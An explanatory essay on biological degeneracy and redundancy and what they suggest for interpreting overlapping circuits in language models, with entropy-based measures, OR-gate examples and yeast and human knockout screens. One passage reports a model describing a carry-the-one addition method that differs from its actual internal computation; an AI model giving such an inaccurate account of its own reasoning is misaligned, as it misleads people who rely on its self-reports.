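# Biological Degeneracy as a Precedent for Explaining Redundant Computation in Language Models

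## Degeneracy in biology and redundancy in language models

In biology, degeneracy means that structurally different elements perform the same function in some conditions and different functions in others. Genes, antibodies, nervous systems and the muscles that move a limb all show it. Degeneracy makes living things hard to explain, because removing one part often produces no visible change when a different part does the same work. Researchers who study the internals of large language models have met a similar difficulty. Several parts of a model can make the same next word more likely, so switching one off may leave the answer unchanged. Biologists have spent decades developing methods for explaining such systems, but how much of that experience applies to trained neural networks is an open question.

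### Overlap in living systems

The textbook example of degeneracy is the genetic code. Cells build proteins by reading a genetic message three letters at a time. Each three-letter word, or codon, stands for one amino acid (a building block of proteins) or for "stop". The four letters make 64 codons. Three mean stop, which leaves 61 for 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have more than one codon. Six codons add serine to a growing protein: UCU, UCC, UCA, UCG, AGU and AGC.

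UCU and AGU both code for serine, but the same mutation can affect them differently. If a copying error changes the last letter to A, UCU becomes UCA, which still codes for serine, while AGU becomes AGA, which codes for arginine.

Antibodies show the pattern in a messier form. An animal carries a huge assortment of antibodies with different binding sites, and several of them will bind any given target, some tightly and some loosely. Two antibodies that both bind this year's virus may differ in how well they bind next year's strain.

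Gerald Edelman, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the structure of antibodies, and Joseph Gally collected such cases in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Their table covers 22 levels of biological organisation. The lower levels include the genetic code and protein folding, where many different chains of amino acids take up much the same shape. Metabolism is included because cells have parallel pathways for making and breaking down the same compounds, and nutrition because very different diets can feed an animal equally well. The table also includes body movements, which many patterns of muscle contraction can produce, and communication between animals. This breadth is good evidence that degeneracy occurs throughout biology, but the table doesn't measure how degenerate a particular system is. Edelman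 and two colleagues had already proposed formulas for that.

Redundancy is a narrower idea, in which the elements are identical or interchangeable and do the same thing in every condition. Whitacre and Bender, in *Networked buffering* (2010), reserve the word for identical components with identical functions. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an immunology review, illustrates the difference with a redundant boat that has two engines and a degenerate boat that has sails and oars. Both engines stop when the fuel runs out, but the oars still work when there is no wind for the sails.

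Edelman and Gally explain degeneracy by contrasting evolution with engineering. An engineer who foresees that a pump might fail installs a spare. Natural selection has no foresight and keeps whatever works well enough. Parts that arose for different reasons, and still do different jobs, come to overlap in some of what they do. Edelman and Gally argue that this overlap is why deleting a gene so often has no visible effect, and that natural selection both requires degeneracy and inevitably produces it.

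Parts with overlapping functions usually do other things too, a property neuroscientists call multifunctionality. *Multistability and metastability*, a paper on coordination in the brain, gives the example of fronto-parietal regions, which take part in perceiving ambiguous images and in many other tasks. A part that does jobs A and B can replace a part that does A and C, but only for A. The claim that two parts have the same function is therefore incomplete unless it specifies an output and a range of conditions, since it can be true for one output and false for another.

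*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), on movement control, turns this into a standard of proof. An experimenter has to find several solutions that produce the same behaviour, describe the internal workings of each, and test them in contexts for which they were not selected. Few experiments do all three. Without the last step, counting solutions cannot distinguish degeneracy from plain duplication.

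### How a language model computes

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. It writes a sentence by choosing a token, adding it to the input, and repeating the procedure. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, an old model that researchers still use in experiments, has 12 layers.

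Each token position has a long list of numbers attached to it, the residual stream, which runs through all the layers. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after the last layer, L, as a plain sum (leaving out a rescaling step):

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

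Here $h_0$ encodes the input text, and the two kinds of component in layer $k$ contribute the other terms. The model converts the final sum into probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, mixes their contents according to those weights, and writes the result into the stream. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each layer, and different heads pick out different things. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately through a large set of artificial neurons, and often supplies facts. After "Michael Jordan plays", for instance, heads carry the name to later positions and MLPs help retrieve "basketball". Single neurons commonly respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity, which is the closest parallel in a model to a multifunctional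 brain region.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, compare a transformer to a jury that works in relays. Each day a new panel, representing a layer, reads some of the notes on a shared table, which represents the residual stream, and adds its own. No one presides, but on the last day the jury must give one verdict. The analogy illustrates how overlap could arise. Notes stay on the table unless someone cancels them, so two jurors can reach the same conclusion from different evidence and both notes count. The transformer design allows such overlap but does not require it.

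Researchers find out which components of a language model matter by interfering with them. In ablation, they replace a component's output with zero, its average over many texts, or its value on another text, and see what changes. In activation patching, they copy a component's internal value from one run of the model into another. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are", and "The key on the cabinet" calls for "is". Researchers run the model on both phrases and record the internal values, then run it on the plural phrase again with one component's value replaced by its value from the singular run. If the prediction changes from "are" to "is", the model needed that component's normal value, at least with everything else in place. Patching in this direction is also a kind of ablation. Copying the value from the plural run into the singular run instead tests whether that value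 alone is enough to produce "are".

A circuit is a small subgraph of components and connections that recovers most of the model's performance on one task. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) puts the usual size at no more than 5 per cent of the model and states the standard requirement that ablating the circuit destroys performance while ablating everything else does not. Researchers call a circuit faithful when it alone reproduces the model's behaviour, though in practice they often accept 80 per cent. In neuroscience, a circuit is a set of physically connected neurons that researchers can trace under a microscope. In a transformer, almost every component connects to every later one through the residual stream, so which subgraph counts as the circuit depends on the search procedure used to select it.

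Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, is different in kind because anyone can read it. Each token becomes input for the ones that follow, so the text works as a scratchpad, and models use it to solve problems that they get wrong when they have to answer immediately. The text also looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it may not be one. Faithfulness has another sense here, the extent to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

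Queloz and Beckmann cite a case in which Claude's account of its method differed widely from its actual computation. To add 36 and 59, one pathway inside the model estimated a sum of around 92 while another used the last digits to determine that the answer ends in 5, and together they gave 95. Each pathway supplies only part of the answer, so neither is a backup for the other. When a user asked for the method, the model described the schoolbook procedure of adding the ones and carrying. The model gave this description after the answer, so it is not a chain of thought, but the same mismatch can arise in chains of thought.

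### One mechanism for each behaviour

Most work on circuits has assumed that each behaviour has a single mechanism to find. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, call this the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis and point out that benchmarks assume it. Some score a search by how closely its result matches a single correct circuit planted in an artificial network. Others favour the smallest circuit that does the task, on the assumption that further compression leads to a unique core. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains that the usual workflow averages importance scores over all the examples of a task and returns one circuit. If the model handled half the examples one way and half another, this workflow would not reveal it.

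The assumption is a reasonable starting point and has led researchers to components that do affect behaviour, but overlap between components undermines it. Suppose two heads each write the right name into the stream, and either alone is enough. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so an experimenter who tests parts singly concludes that neither matters. In a test of sufficiency, each head restores the answer by itself, so whichever one the experimenter tries first looks like the mechanism. Queloz and Beckmann describe a related error, the localisation fallacy, in which a researcher finds a sound circuit, later meets cases where it is inactive, and concludes that the model has no sound basis for its answers there. That conclusion follows only if no other circuit could have produced those answers.

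Chen and colleagues tested the assumption on GPT-2 with indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They searched for a subgraph that does the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched for a second with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two subgraphs have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both get every example right, but they share 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1 per cent.

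That is strong evidence against a unique circuit, but it does not show that one subgraph can take over when the other is lost. When Chen and colleagues removed only one subgraph's connections from the model, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, roughly chance for a choice between two names, even though more than nine tenths of the other subgraph remained. Either the 96 connections the subgraphs share matter a good deal, or the rest of the model interferes. The search was also designed to find a different subgraph, so it shows that alternatives exist but not how much the intact model relies on each.

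Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) interpret this sort of variety differently in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five small models on a single copying task, changing only how common the words were, and even repeated searches under the same condition gave different circuits. Yet connections found with rare words also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the search picks one subgraph from a family of equivalents, and that structural differences are not evidence of different mechanisms. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. The search method also affects which circuit is found. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), two methods applied to the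 same task found circuits that had an overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one of those methods found circuits for two different tasks that had an overlap of 0.56.

Bayat Makou and colleagues liken their finding to Edelman and Gally's degeneracy, but the likeness is only partial. By the biological definition, degeneracy differs from redundancy in that the overlapping structures behave differently under some conditions. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for such conditions in their circuits and found none, and Chen and colleagues did not look for them. The language model literature therefore has plenty of evidence of overlap, but much less on whether that overlap is degeneracy or redundancy.

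### Two senses of degeneracy, and one analogy

Machine-learning theorists already use the word degeneracy for something else. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to lower its loss, a score of how badly it predicts the training text. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of the weights, and it is degenerate where many settings of the weights give the same loss. In an attention head, for example, two of the weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other doesn't change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), argue that this degeneracy obscures a network's computational features. Theorists use the local learning coefficient to measure how degenerate the landscape is around a given solution.

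This sense compares alternative settings of a whole network, whereas a biologist who calls two antibodies degenerate is comparing parts that coexist in one animal. The doubled and halved matrices would not count as degenerate in biology, because the two versions of the network behave the same on every input. The two senses are closest when separately trained networks reach equal loss but disagree on unfamiliar text.

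Interpretability researchers borrow from biology. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) titled their study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and Anthropic presented the results to the public as a tour of "AI biology". The essay *Interpretability through two lenses* compares models to a sourdough starter or a bonsai, which people grow rather than build, and mentions a study that offers an "embryology" of a language model. Its author would prefer to look for general laws, as physicists do, and says in the discussion below the essay that the contrast between biology and physics is "mostly an analogy".

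Most of what this work borrows from biology is vocabulary. The one solid similarity is that language models, like organisms, have no engineer of the kind Edelman and Gally describe, who installs overlapping parts as spares. Barez and colleagues note that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Models differ from animals in the experiments they allow. A researcher can rerun exactly the same input, record every internal number, and restore an ablated head with no lasting effect.

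Methods depend on details like these, so the analogy needs to be tested one practice at a time. One example is the gene knockout, which permanently removes a gene's function from an organism. A mouse that lacks a gene has usually developed without it since it was an embryo, so its body has had weeks to adjust. An attention head, by contrast, is ablated partway through a computation that lasts a fraction of a second, in a model that was trained with that head present.

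## Measuring degeneracy and redundancy

A measure that separated degeneracy from redundancy would help to decide whether the overlapping circuits in GPT-2 are different mechanisms or interchangeable versions of one. Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure of each property in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (1999), and researchers still build on their formulas. Both measures depend on how each part can affect a chosen output and how far those effects overlap. They don't compare structure, because no two living neurons are identical and almost everything in a brain would count as different by structure alone.

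### From noise to two numbers

The calculation needs a system X of n elements and an output O, which the investigator chooses. O might be the activity of the nerve cells that drive a muscle. The next ingredient is entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a variable is. If the variable takes its i-th value with probability $p_i$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.811 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. A two-headed coin has 0 bits.

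Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$MI(X;O) = H(X) + H(O) - H(X,O)$$

Here $H(X,O)$ is the entropy of X and O together. If X is a fair coin flip and O copies it, the pair has 1 bit of entropy, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If O is instead an independent fair coin flip, the pair has 2 bits and the mutual information is zero.

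Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot show which variable acts on which. A spinal neuron may share information with a muscle because it drives the muscle, because sensors in the muscle send signals back to it, or because signals from the brain reach both. To measure the effect of a subset of elements on the output, Tononi and colleagues inject independent random noise into each element of the subset and none into the others. Any variation in the output must then come from that subset. They compute the mutual information between the subset and the output, written $MI^P$, and repeat this for every subset.

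Redundancy is the sum of what the elements carry singly, minus what the whole system carries:

$$R(X;O) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} MI^P(X_i;O) - MI^P(X;O)$$

Degeneracy takes in the sizes in between:

$$D(X;O) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left[ \langle MI^P(X^k;O) \rangle - \frac{k}{n} MI^P(X;O) \right]$$

The angle brackets mean an average over all subsets of k elements. The subtracted term is the information that k elements would supply if information grew in proportion to their number. D sums the difference between these two terms over all subset sizes. When each element has a separate effect on the output, the difference is zero at every size, and both R and D are zero.

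### An OR gate with two inputs

An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. It is about the simplest device in which either of two parts can produce the same result. If noise turns both inputs into independent fair coin flips, three of the four equally likely combinations give an output of 1, so the output's entropy is 0.811 bits. The inputs fully determine the output, so the mutual information between them and the output is also 0.811 bits.

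What a single input carries depends on the state of the other one:

| State of the other input | Bits from each input alone | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.189 | 0.594 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.811 | −0.406 |
| also noisy | 0.311 | −0.189 | −0.094 |

When the other input is 0, the output follows the noisy input, which therefore carries 1 bit. When the other input is 1, the output stays at 1 regardless of the noisy input. The wiring is the same in every row, yet the result ranges from clearly positive to clearly negative. The 1999 procedure, which adds no noise outside the chosen subset, gives the result in either the first or the second row, depending on the background state.

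The negative value occurs when both inputs are 1, where an experimenter can remove either one and see no change. This is the silent knockout that made biologists interested in degeneracy. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* (Kocaoglu and Alexander, 2022) describes a system as highly degenerate when a disturbance to some of its parts leaves the output unaffected. But here the formula gives a lower D, because a part whose disturbance has no effect on the output has zero mutual information with it. D is high when many parts could each drive the output while the others are idle.

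Two elements, as in the gate, are too few to distinguish degeneracy from redundancy. When n = 2, the formula for D reduces to R/2 for any system, as in every row of the table. Treating each of the two subgraphs that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 as one element would therefore give no separate measure of degeneracy.

### Exact copies

Now suppose that n elements are exact copies, and that any of them, alone or together, pass the same m bits to the output. Every mutual information in the formulas equals m, so

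$$R = nm - m = m(n-1)$$

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(m - \frac{k}{n}m\right) = \frac{m(n-1)}{2}$$

Ten copies of a one-bit signal have R = 9 and D = 4.5. The factor n − 1 also appears in total correlation, which measures how far a set of variables departs from independence. *The many faces of multivariate information* (2026) explains that total correlation is highest when all the elements are copies, and then equals n − 1 times the entropy of one element.

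A degeneracy of 4.5 conflicts with a claim that Florent Paclet and Paul Duprat make in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, which restates the 1999 measures for the study of movement. They hold that a fully redundant system is not degenerate, and argue from an equivalent form of the formula:

$$D(X;O) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\frac{k}{n}R(X;O) - \langle R(X^k;O)\rangle\right]$$

The overlap among k copies is m(k − 1), which is less than the proportional share, m(n − 1)k/n, whenever k is less than n. The two terms would cancel only if the overlap were proportional to the number of copies, as their reading assumes. For two copies out of ten, with m = 1, the overlap is 1 bit and the proportional share is 1.8 bits. Summed over all subset sizes, the shortfall is again m(n − 1)/2. If no subset carries more information than the whole system, exact copies have the highest D possible for a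 given total amount of information.

The original result was more modest. Paclet and Duprat themselves report that Tononi and colleagues found high overlap and low degeneracy in a network where every unit connects to every other, so that all units influence the output in the same way. Degeneracy here is low relative to other systems, and an idealised family of systems shows the comparison. Let each of ten elements carry 1 bit, and let any K of them together carry all the information in the system. (With two numbers and their sum, for instance, any two give you the third.) A subset then gains 1 bit with each added element up to size K and nothing after that. The formulas become R = m(n − K) and D = mK(n − K)/2.

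| Elements needed for all the information (K) | Total bits | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 10 (independent) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Degeneracy is highest when each element contributes something of its own and any half of the elements is enough. This fits the idea behind the measure and Whitacre's (2010) report, in *Degeneracy*, that networks with high D in the 1999 simulations also had high complexity, meaning that their parts were both specialised and well integrated. Complexity was low when neurons fired independently and when they all fired together.

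The table also shows that D cannot be interpreted alone. Ten copies and a system that needs nine of its ten elements both have a D of 4.5, although the first has nine spares and the second only one. Their R values differ, so an investigator who wants to call something degenerate has to report both D and R, preferably with the total information.

### What changes the verdict

R is also hard to interpret when elements carry synergy, which is information available only when they are considered together. *Quantifying multivariate redundancy with maximum entropy decompositions* (2017) shows that co-information, a standard measure of three-way overlap, equals redundancy minus synergy. For two elements under one noise setting, R equals co-information. So R = 0 may mean that there is no overlap, or that overlap and synergy are equal.

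The measures capture how much a part influences the output, which is different from whether it can stand in for a missing part. An exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, shows the difference. With the other input fixed at either value, each input completely controls the output and carries 1 bit. Both together also carry 1 bit, so R = 1 and D = 0.5, the same as for two exact copies of a one-bit signal. Yet neither input can replace the other, because the right answer depends on both. If both inputs are noisy, each alone carries nothing and R falls to −1. Ay and Krakauer's 2006 framework for the robustness of biological networks measures a node's causal contribution separately from how far the network's function shifts after the node is removed.

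Whether a system is redundant or degenerate also depends on what we count as part of an element. Albantakis and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with four neurons that feed a fifth. In one version, each input is strong enough to make the fifth neuron fire by itself, and they call the four inputs redundant. In the other, the inputs have different strengths, none is enough alone, and only certain combinations make the fifth neuron fire. They call those combinations degenerate. Paclet and Duprat point out that the input neurons are the same in both versions and only the strength of the connections has changed. The second version has four different elements if the connection counts as part of the element, but it is redundant if only the cell body counts.

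Suppose that the fifth neuron fires when its input reaches 10, and that when a subset of inputs is noisy, the others are silent. The first version is then an OR gate with four inputs, for which R = 3.66 and D = 1.85. For the second version, take input strengths of 8, 6, 5 and 3. The neuron fires if the 8 is paired with any other input or the 6 with the 5, but no other pair is enough. No input can make it fire alone, so R = −0.99, and D = −0.01. The first version, which Albantakis and colleagues call redundant, therefore has much higher degeneracy. This ranking depends on the background, because if the strongest input is already on, any one of the other three is enough and the second version becomes an OR gate.

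The choice of output matters just as much. Two patterns of nerve activity that bend the elbow by 43 and 47 degrees may count as equivalent if the output is the size of the movement, but as different if it is the timing of the nerve impulses. Paclet and Duprat compare degeneracy to solubility, a real property that exists only relative to a solvent. They treat degeneracy as a property of a system, an output and a perturbation taken together.

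To use this, they propose computing D twice, first with muscle activation as the output and then with the movement itself. The second value minus the first would measure what the body adds to the nervous system's degeneracy. They expect this difference to be positive and to grow with the number of muscles that cross a joint. They would treat a negative difference as an error, on the ground that a step that loses information can only make more solutions equivalent, but the formula allows negative differences. If a limb were so stiff that it never moved, whatever the muscles did, the step from activation to movement would lose all the information. Every term of D for movement would then be zero, and the difference would be negative whenever D for activation was positive. Their article is conceptual and reports no measurements, so nobody yet knows how often real limbs would give a negative difference.

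*Systematic Measures of Biological Networks, Part II* (Li and Yi, 2016) adapts the measure to networks described by differential equations. It tries every way of dividing the variables into inputs and outputs and keeps the one with the highest degeneracy, so no one has to choose the output by hand. It also sets negative terms to zero. This makes the measure easier to prove theorems about, but a gate like the one above would then score 0 where the original formula gives −0.406, losing the negative value that indicates something else is going on.

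Kocaoglu and Alexander tested the measure on random Boolean networks, simple models of gene regulation in which each gene is on or off and a logical rule sets its next state. Each network had ten genes, with five picked at random as the output. They added noise by flipping the chosen genes with a probability of 0.25 and disconnected more and more genes. Degeneracy rose, although it should fall as a network loses connections. They suspected that a disconnected gene stays constant, and that the measure cannot distinguish this from a gene that holds steady because several others support it. When they gave every gene a 0.05 probability of flipping, degeneracy fell with the damage and was lowest when no connections remained. But an investigator studying a real network has to work with whatever noise it has, and might accept the first result if they didn't already know that degeneracy should fall.

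Entropy is also hard to estimate in large networks, because a simulation has to visit the possible states often enough to count them. One hundred on-off elements have 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. In Kocaoglu and Alexander's larger runs, the estimated entropy stopped growing once they disturbed more than about 20 of 100 genes. They concluded that the calculation in its usual form is unfeasible even for moderately large networks. Tononi and colleagues had avoided this problem by using linear systems with Gaussian noise, where the entropy can be calculated directly from the covariances between the variables.

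Later researchers use a coarser description instead. Li and Li (2019), in *Entropy, Mutual Information, and Systematic Measures of Structured Spiking Neural Networks*, simulated up to 12,800 neurons in 32 groups and counted the spikes in each time window, ignoring their order. Paclet and Duprat would group the roughly fifty parameters of their spinal model into a few blocks, one for each nerve pathway. They acknowledge that moving the boundaries between blocks changes D even though the circuit stays the same.

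### What it would take to measure a transformer

For GPT-2 Small completing the sentence about John and Mary, which should end in "Mary", the elements could be the model's 144 attention heads, and the output could be whether the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". As noise, an experimenter could replace a head's output with its output on some other text, drawn at random and separately for each head. Every replacement is then a value the head actually produces, which might not be true of artificial noise.

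Measuring mutual information doesn't require counting the states of the heads, which makes one of the obstacles above smaller. A transformer's probabilities follow exactly from its input and its internal values. If only the chosen heads are noisy, their replacement values determine the output, and the mutual information equals the entropy of the output. If the model prefers "Mary" in 90 per cent of the noisy runs, the mutual information is 0.469 bits. There are about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of heads, but computing D requires only an average for each subset size, which a random sample can estimate. A hundred subsets of each size and a thousand noisy runs for each subset would take 14.4 million runs for one sentence, which is a lot of computation for one number but feasible for so small a model.

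Choosing the output is harder. An output with only two possible answers can carry at most 1 bit, so it cannot reach the middle of the table of ten elements, where degeneracy is highest. A finer output, such as the exact difference between the two names' scores, brings back a problem that Paclet and Duprat describe. When everything outside the subset is frozen and the output varies continuously, the estimated information keeps growing with the number of runs. They recommend leaving a little noise on the other elements, but the size of that noise affects the result and has to be reported with it. Sorting the score differences into a few dozen bins would also work, but the bin width would affect the result too and would have to be reported.

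D grows with the number of elements, so raw values for different models would not be comparable. D would also change if the elements were single neurons instead of heads. A small but useful experiment would compare a trained model with a copy in which some heads have been duplicated, because the correct result for the duplicates is known in advance.

Published applications of the measure include abstract networks, detailed electrical models of nerve cells, genetic networks and spiking models of the visual cortex. For artificial networks, Paclet and Duprat cite a framework by Huang and colleagues (2025), which compares separately trained recurrent networks and gives no value for a single network. None of this work involves a transformer. Someone may have calculated the measure for one elsewhere, but researchers don't routinely use it to study language models.

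The OR gate problem would also arise in a language model. When two heads can each supply "Mary" alone, ablating only one of them doesn't reveal its role. These heads behave like the gate with both inputs at 1, so a model with many working backups could have a negative D on exactly the sentences where the backups matter. To detect the overlap, the experimenter has to silence one head while disturbing the other.

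## Removing parts singly and in combination

Geneticists met the OR gate problem when they began to delete genes one at a time. Edelman and Gally reported in 2001 that up to 30 per cent of mouse knockouts had little visible effect, and that fewer than half of more than 500 gene deletions in yeast slowed growth. Later counts cover nearly all of the roughly 6,000 genes in budding yeast. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions* (Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2018) reports that only about 1,000 of them are essential, and that deleting any one of another 1,000 or so slows growth in standard laboratory conditions. Yeast can lose any one of the remaining 4,000 or so with little effect on growth.

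Deleting a gene may have no visible effect simply because the laboratory doesn't provide the conditions in which the gene matters. But if the reason is that another gene does the same job, deleting both should expose the overlap. Edelman and Gally give an example from fruit flies. Fasciclin I is a protein on the surface of nerve cells that helps them stick to one another, and Abelson kinase is an enzyme inside cells that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. Flies that lack only one develop fairly normally, but flies that lack both have severe defects in the wiring of the nervous system. The two molecules have different structures and do different chemistry, so neither is a spare copy of the other.

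### The genetic interaction score

A double knockout that does more harm than either single one proves little by itself, because the harm from two unrelated deletions also adds up. Geneticists therefore compare the double mutant with what they would expect if the deletions acted independently. They usually measure fitness, f, as growth relative to a normal strain. If the loss of gene a leaves 95 per cent of normal growth and the loss of gene b leaves 98 per cent, independent effects should multiply. The genetic interaction score is the observed fitness of the double mutant minus the expected one:

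$$\varepsilon = f(ab) - f(a)f(b)$$

In this example the expected fitness is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. If the double mutant grows at only 0.10, then ε = 0.10 − 0.931 = −0.831. A score this negative suggests that either gene alone can do most of what the two do together. In the extreme case, which geneticists call synthetic lethality, cells survive losing either gene but die if they lose both.

A positive score means that the double mutant does better than expected, as can happen when two genes are steps in one pathway. Suppose losing either step halves growth. The expected fitness of the double mutant is 0.25, but losing the second step does no further harm once the pathway is broken, so the observed fitness stays near 0.5 and ε is about +0.25. Scores therefore tend to be negative when either part is enough (an OR arrangement) and positive when both are needed (an AND arrangement).

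### Pairs and triples in yeast

In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016), Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues applied the score to most pairs of yeast genes. Their automated method crosses a strain that lacks one gene with an ordered array of strains that each lack another, and keeps the offspring that lack both. They measured fitness by colony size. Cells die without an essential gene, so for 868 of these genes the team used heat-sensitive versions and grew the cells at a temperature where the gene only partly works.

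Researchers made more than 23 million yeast double mutants covering 5,416 genes, and found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. Kuzmin and colleagues put the number of synthetic lethal pairs, in which yeast can survive losing either gene but not both, at about 10,000.

The map also gives each gene a profile, the pattern of its interactions with all the others. Genes whose proteins work in the same pathway or complex have similar profiles. Even when deleting a gene has no visible effect, its function can therefore be inferred from which other deletions become harmful without it. Positive scores are a weaker guide than the pathway example suggests, because many of them link genes with general effects on cell division or protein upkeep.

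Buffering can also involve more than two genes. If any one of three genes is enough, every single and every double knockout will be silent. Kuzmin and colleagues extended the score to cover three deletions:

$$\tau = f(abc) - f(a)f(b)f(c) - \varepsilon_{ab}f(c) - \varepsilon_{ac}f(b) - \varepsilon_{bc}f(a)$$

The subtracted terms give the fitness predicted from the single and pairwise effects. Suppose that deleting a or b alone is harmless but deleting both cuts growth by half, so that $\varepsilon_{ab}$ is −0.5, and that deleting c reduces growth by 20 per cent, whether alone or together with either a or b. The predicted fitness of the triple mutant is then 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the triple mutant grows at 0.4, τ is zero and the three genes have no joint interaction beyond the one between a and b. If it dies, τ is −0.4.

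They chose 151 gene pairs that varied in how strongly the two genes interact and how similar their profiles are, added 31 more pairs for comparison, and crossed each pair with an array of 1,182 mutants. Among 195,666 triple mutants they found 3,196 negative interactions, which were on average about 25 per cent weaker than the pairwise ones. In about two thirds, the third deletion worsened an interaction that already existed between two of the genes. The remaining third involved connections that the pairwise tests had not shown. From a detailed check of one pair, they estimated that the method misses about 40 per cent of real interactions and has a false positive rate of about 20 per cent.

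Yeast has about 18 million possible pairs of genes and 36 billion possible triples. Kuzmin and colleagues estimated that about 100 million triples interact negatively, on the order of 100 times the number of pairs that do. They had tested only one in every 184,000 triples, so they assumed that untested pairs behave like tested pairs with similar properties, and they consider the result an underestimate. They also estimated that the smallest workable yeast genome would contain more than 70 per cent of the genes, accounting only for pairwise interactions. Deleting genes one at a time identifies about 17 per cent as essential, far fewer than the cell needs.

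### Paired knockouts in human cells

CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made human genes accessible to such experiments. Billmann, Costanzo and colleagues (2026), in *Global genetic interaction network of a human cell maps conserved principles*, made cell lines that each lack one of 222 genes, and in each line knocked out almost every other gene in turn. Of roughly 4 million pairs, about 89,000 interacted. Only 22 per cent of the genes changed the cells' growth when removed alone. The map covers about 2.5 per cent of all possible human gene pairs, according to the University of Bonn's *Understanding How Genes Interact* (2026).

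Most other paired screens concentrate on paralogs, genes that descend from copies of the same ancestral gene. Dede and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplex enCas12a screens detect functional buffering*, noticed that half of the genes that cells always keep switched on had never appeared as necessary in any single-gene screen, and that paralogs were especially common among them. They tested about 400 paralog pairs in three cell lines and found 24 synthetic lethal pairs that single knockouts had missed. In *A next-generation dual guide CRISPR system for genetic interaction library screening* (2025), removing either of the paralogs CNOT7 and CNOT8 had little or no effect on growth, but removing both reduced it significantly.

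Harle, Offord and colleagues (2025), in *A compendium of synthetic lethal gene pairs*, tested how general such results are, using 472 pairs selected as likely candidates and 27 lines of melanoma, lung and pancreatic cancer cells. Only 117 pairs were synthetic lethal in any line. None was synthetic lethal in all 27, though CNOT7 and CNOT8 were in 25. More than half of the 117 were synthetic lethal in five lines or fewer, so two genes may compensate for each other in one kind of cell but not in another.

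Harle and colleagues also used a control that would be useful elsewhere. Cutting DNA can harm a cell whatever the cut disables, and a double knockout involves more cuts than a single one. They therefore paired each single knockout with a cut in a stretch of DNA with no known function, so that both kinds of cell had the same number of cuts.

### Duplicate genes or distributed networks

Paralogs are an obvious explanation when a knockout has no visible effect, but geneticists have disagreed about how much of the buffering they provide. In 2000 Andreas Wagner reasoned that if paralogs provided most of it, deleting a gene should matter less when its paralog is very similar than when the two have diverged a lot. He tested this prediction on yeast data and concluded that interactions among unrelated genes are the major cause of robustness.

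In 2003, Gu and colleagues used fitness measurements for a nearly complete set of single-gene deletions and this time found the expected correlation. Losing a gene with a duplicate was more often harmless than losing a gene without one, and deleting the more active copy was more likely to cause serious harm. They estimated that duplicates compensate for at least a quarter of the deletions that have no visible effect. A later estimate based on dense maps of genetic interactions was also about 25 per cent, which the researchers described as low. The two sides therefore disagree less about the numbers than their wording suggests. Compensation by unrelated genes may explain much of the remainder, along with the deletion of genes that yeast doesn't need in the laboratory.

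The estimate also depends on which pairs are counted. *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast* excludes 32 of 289 duplicate pairs because deleting just one of the two genes was lethal, and acknowledges that this may inflate the share of pairs that look redundant.

It is also unclear why backup copies of genes survive, since evolutionary theory predicts that a fully redundant copy will decay because losing it does not harm the organism. Li, Yuan and Zhang (2010), in *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast*, describe reports of duplicates that buffer each other while sharing little function. They examined about 500 pairs and found that duplicates must overlap in function to buffer each other.

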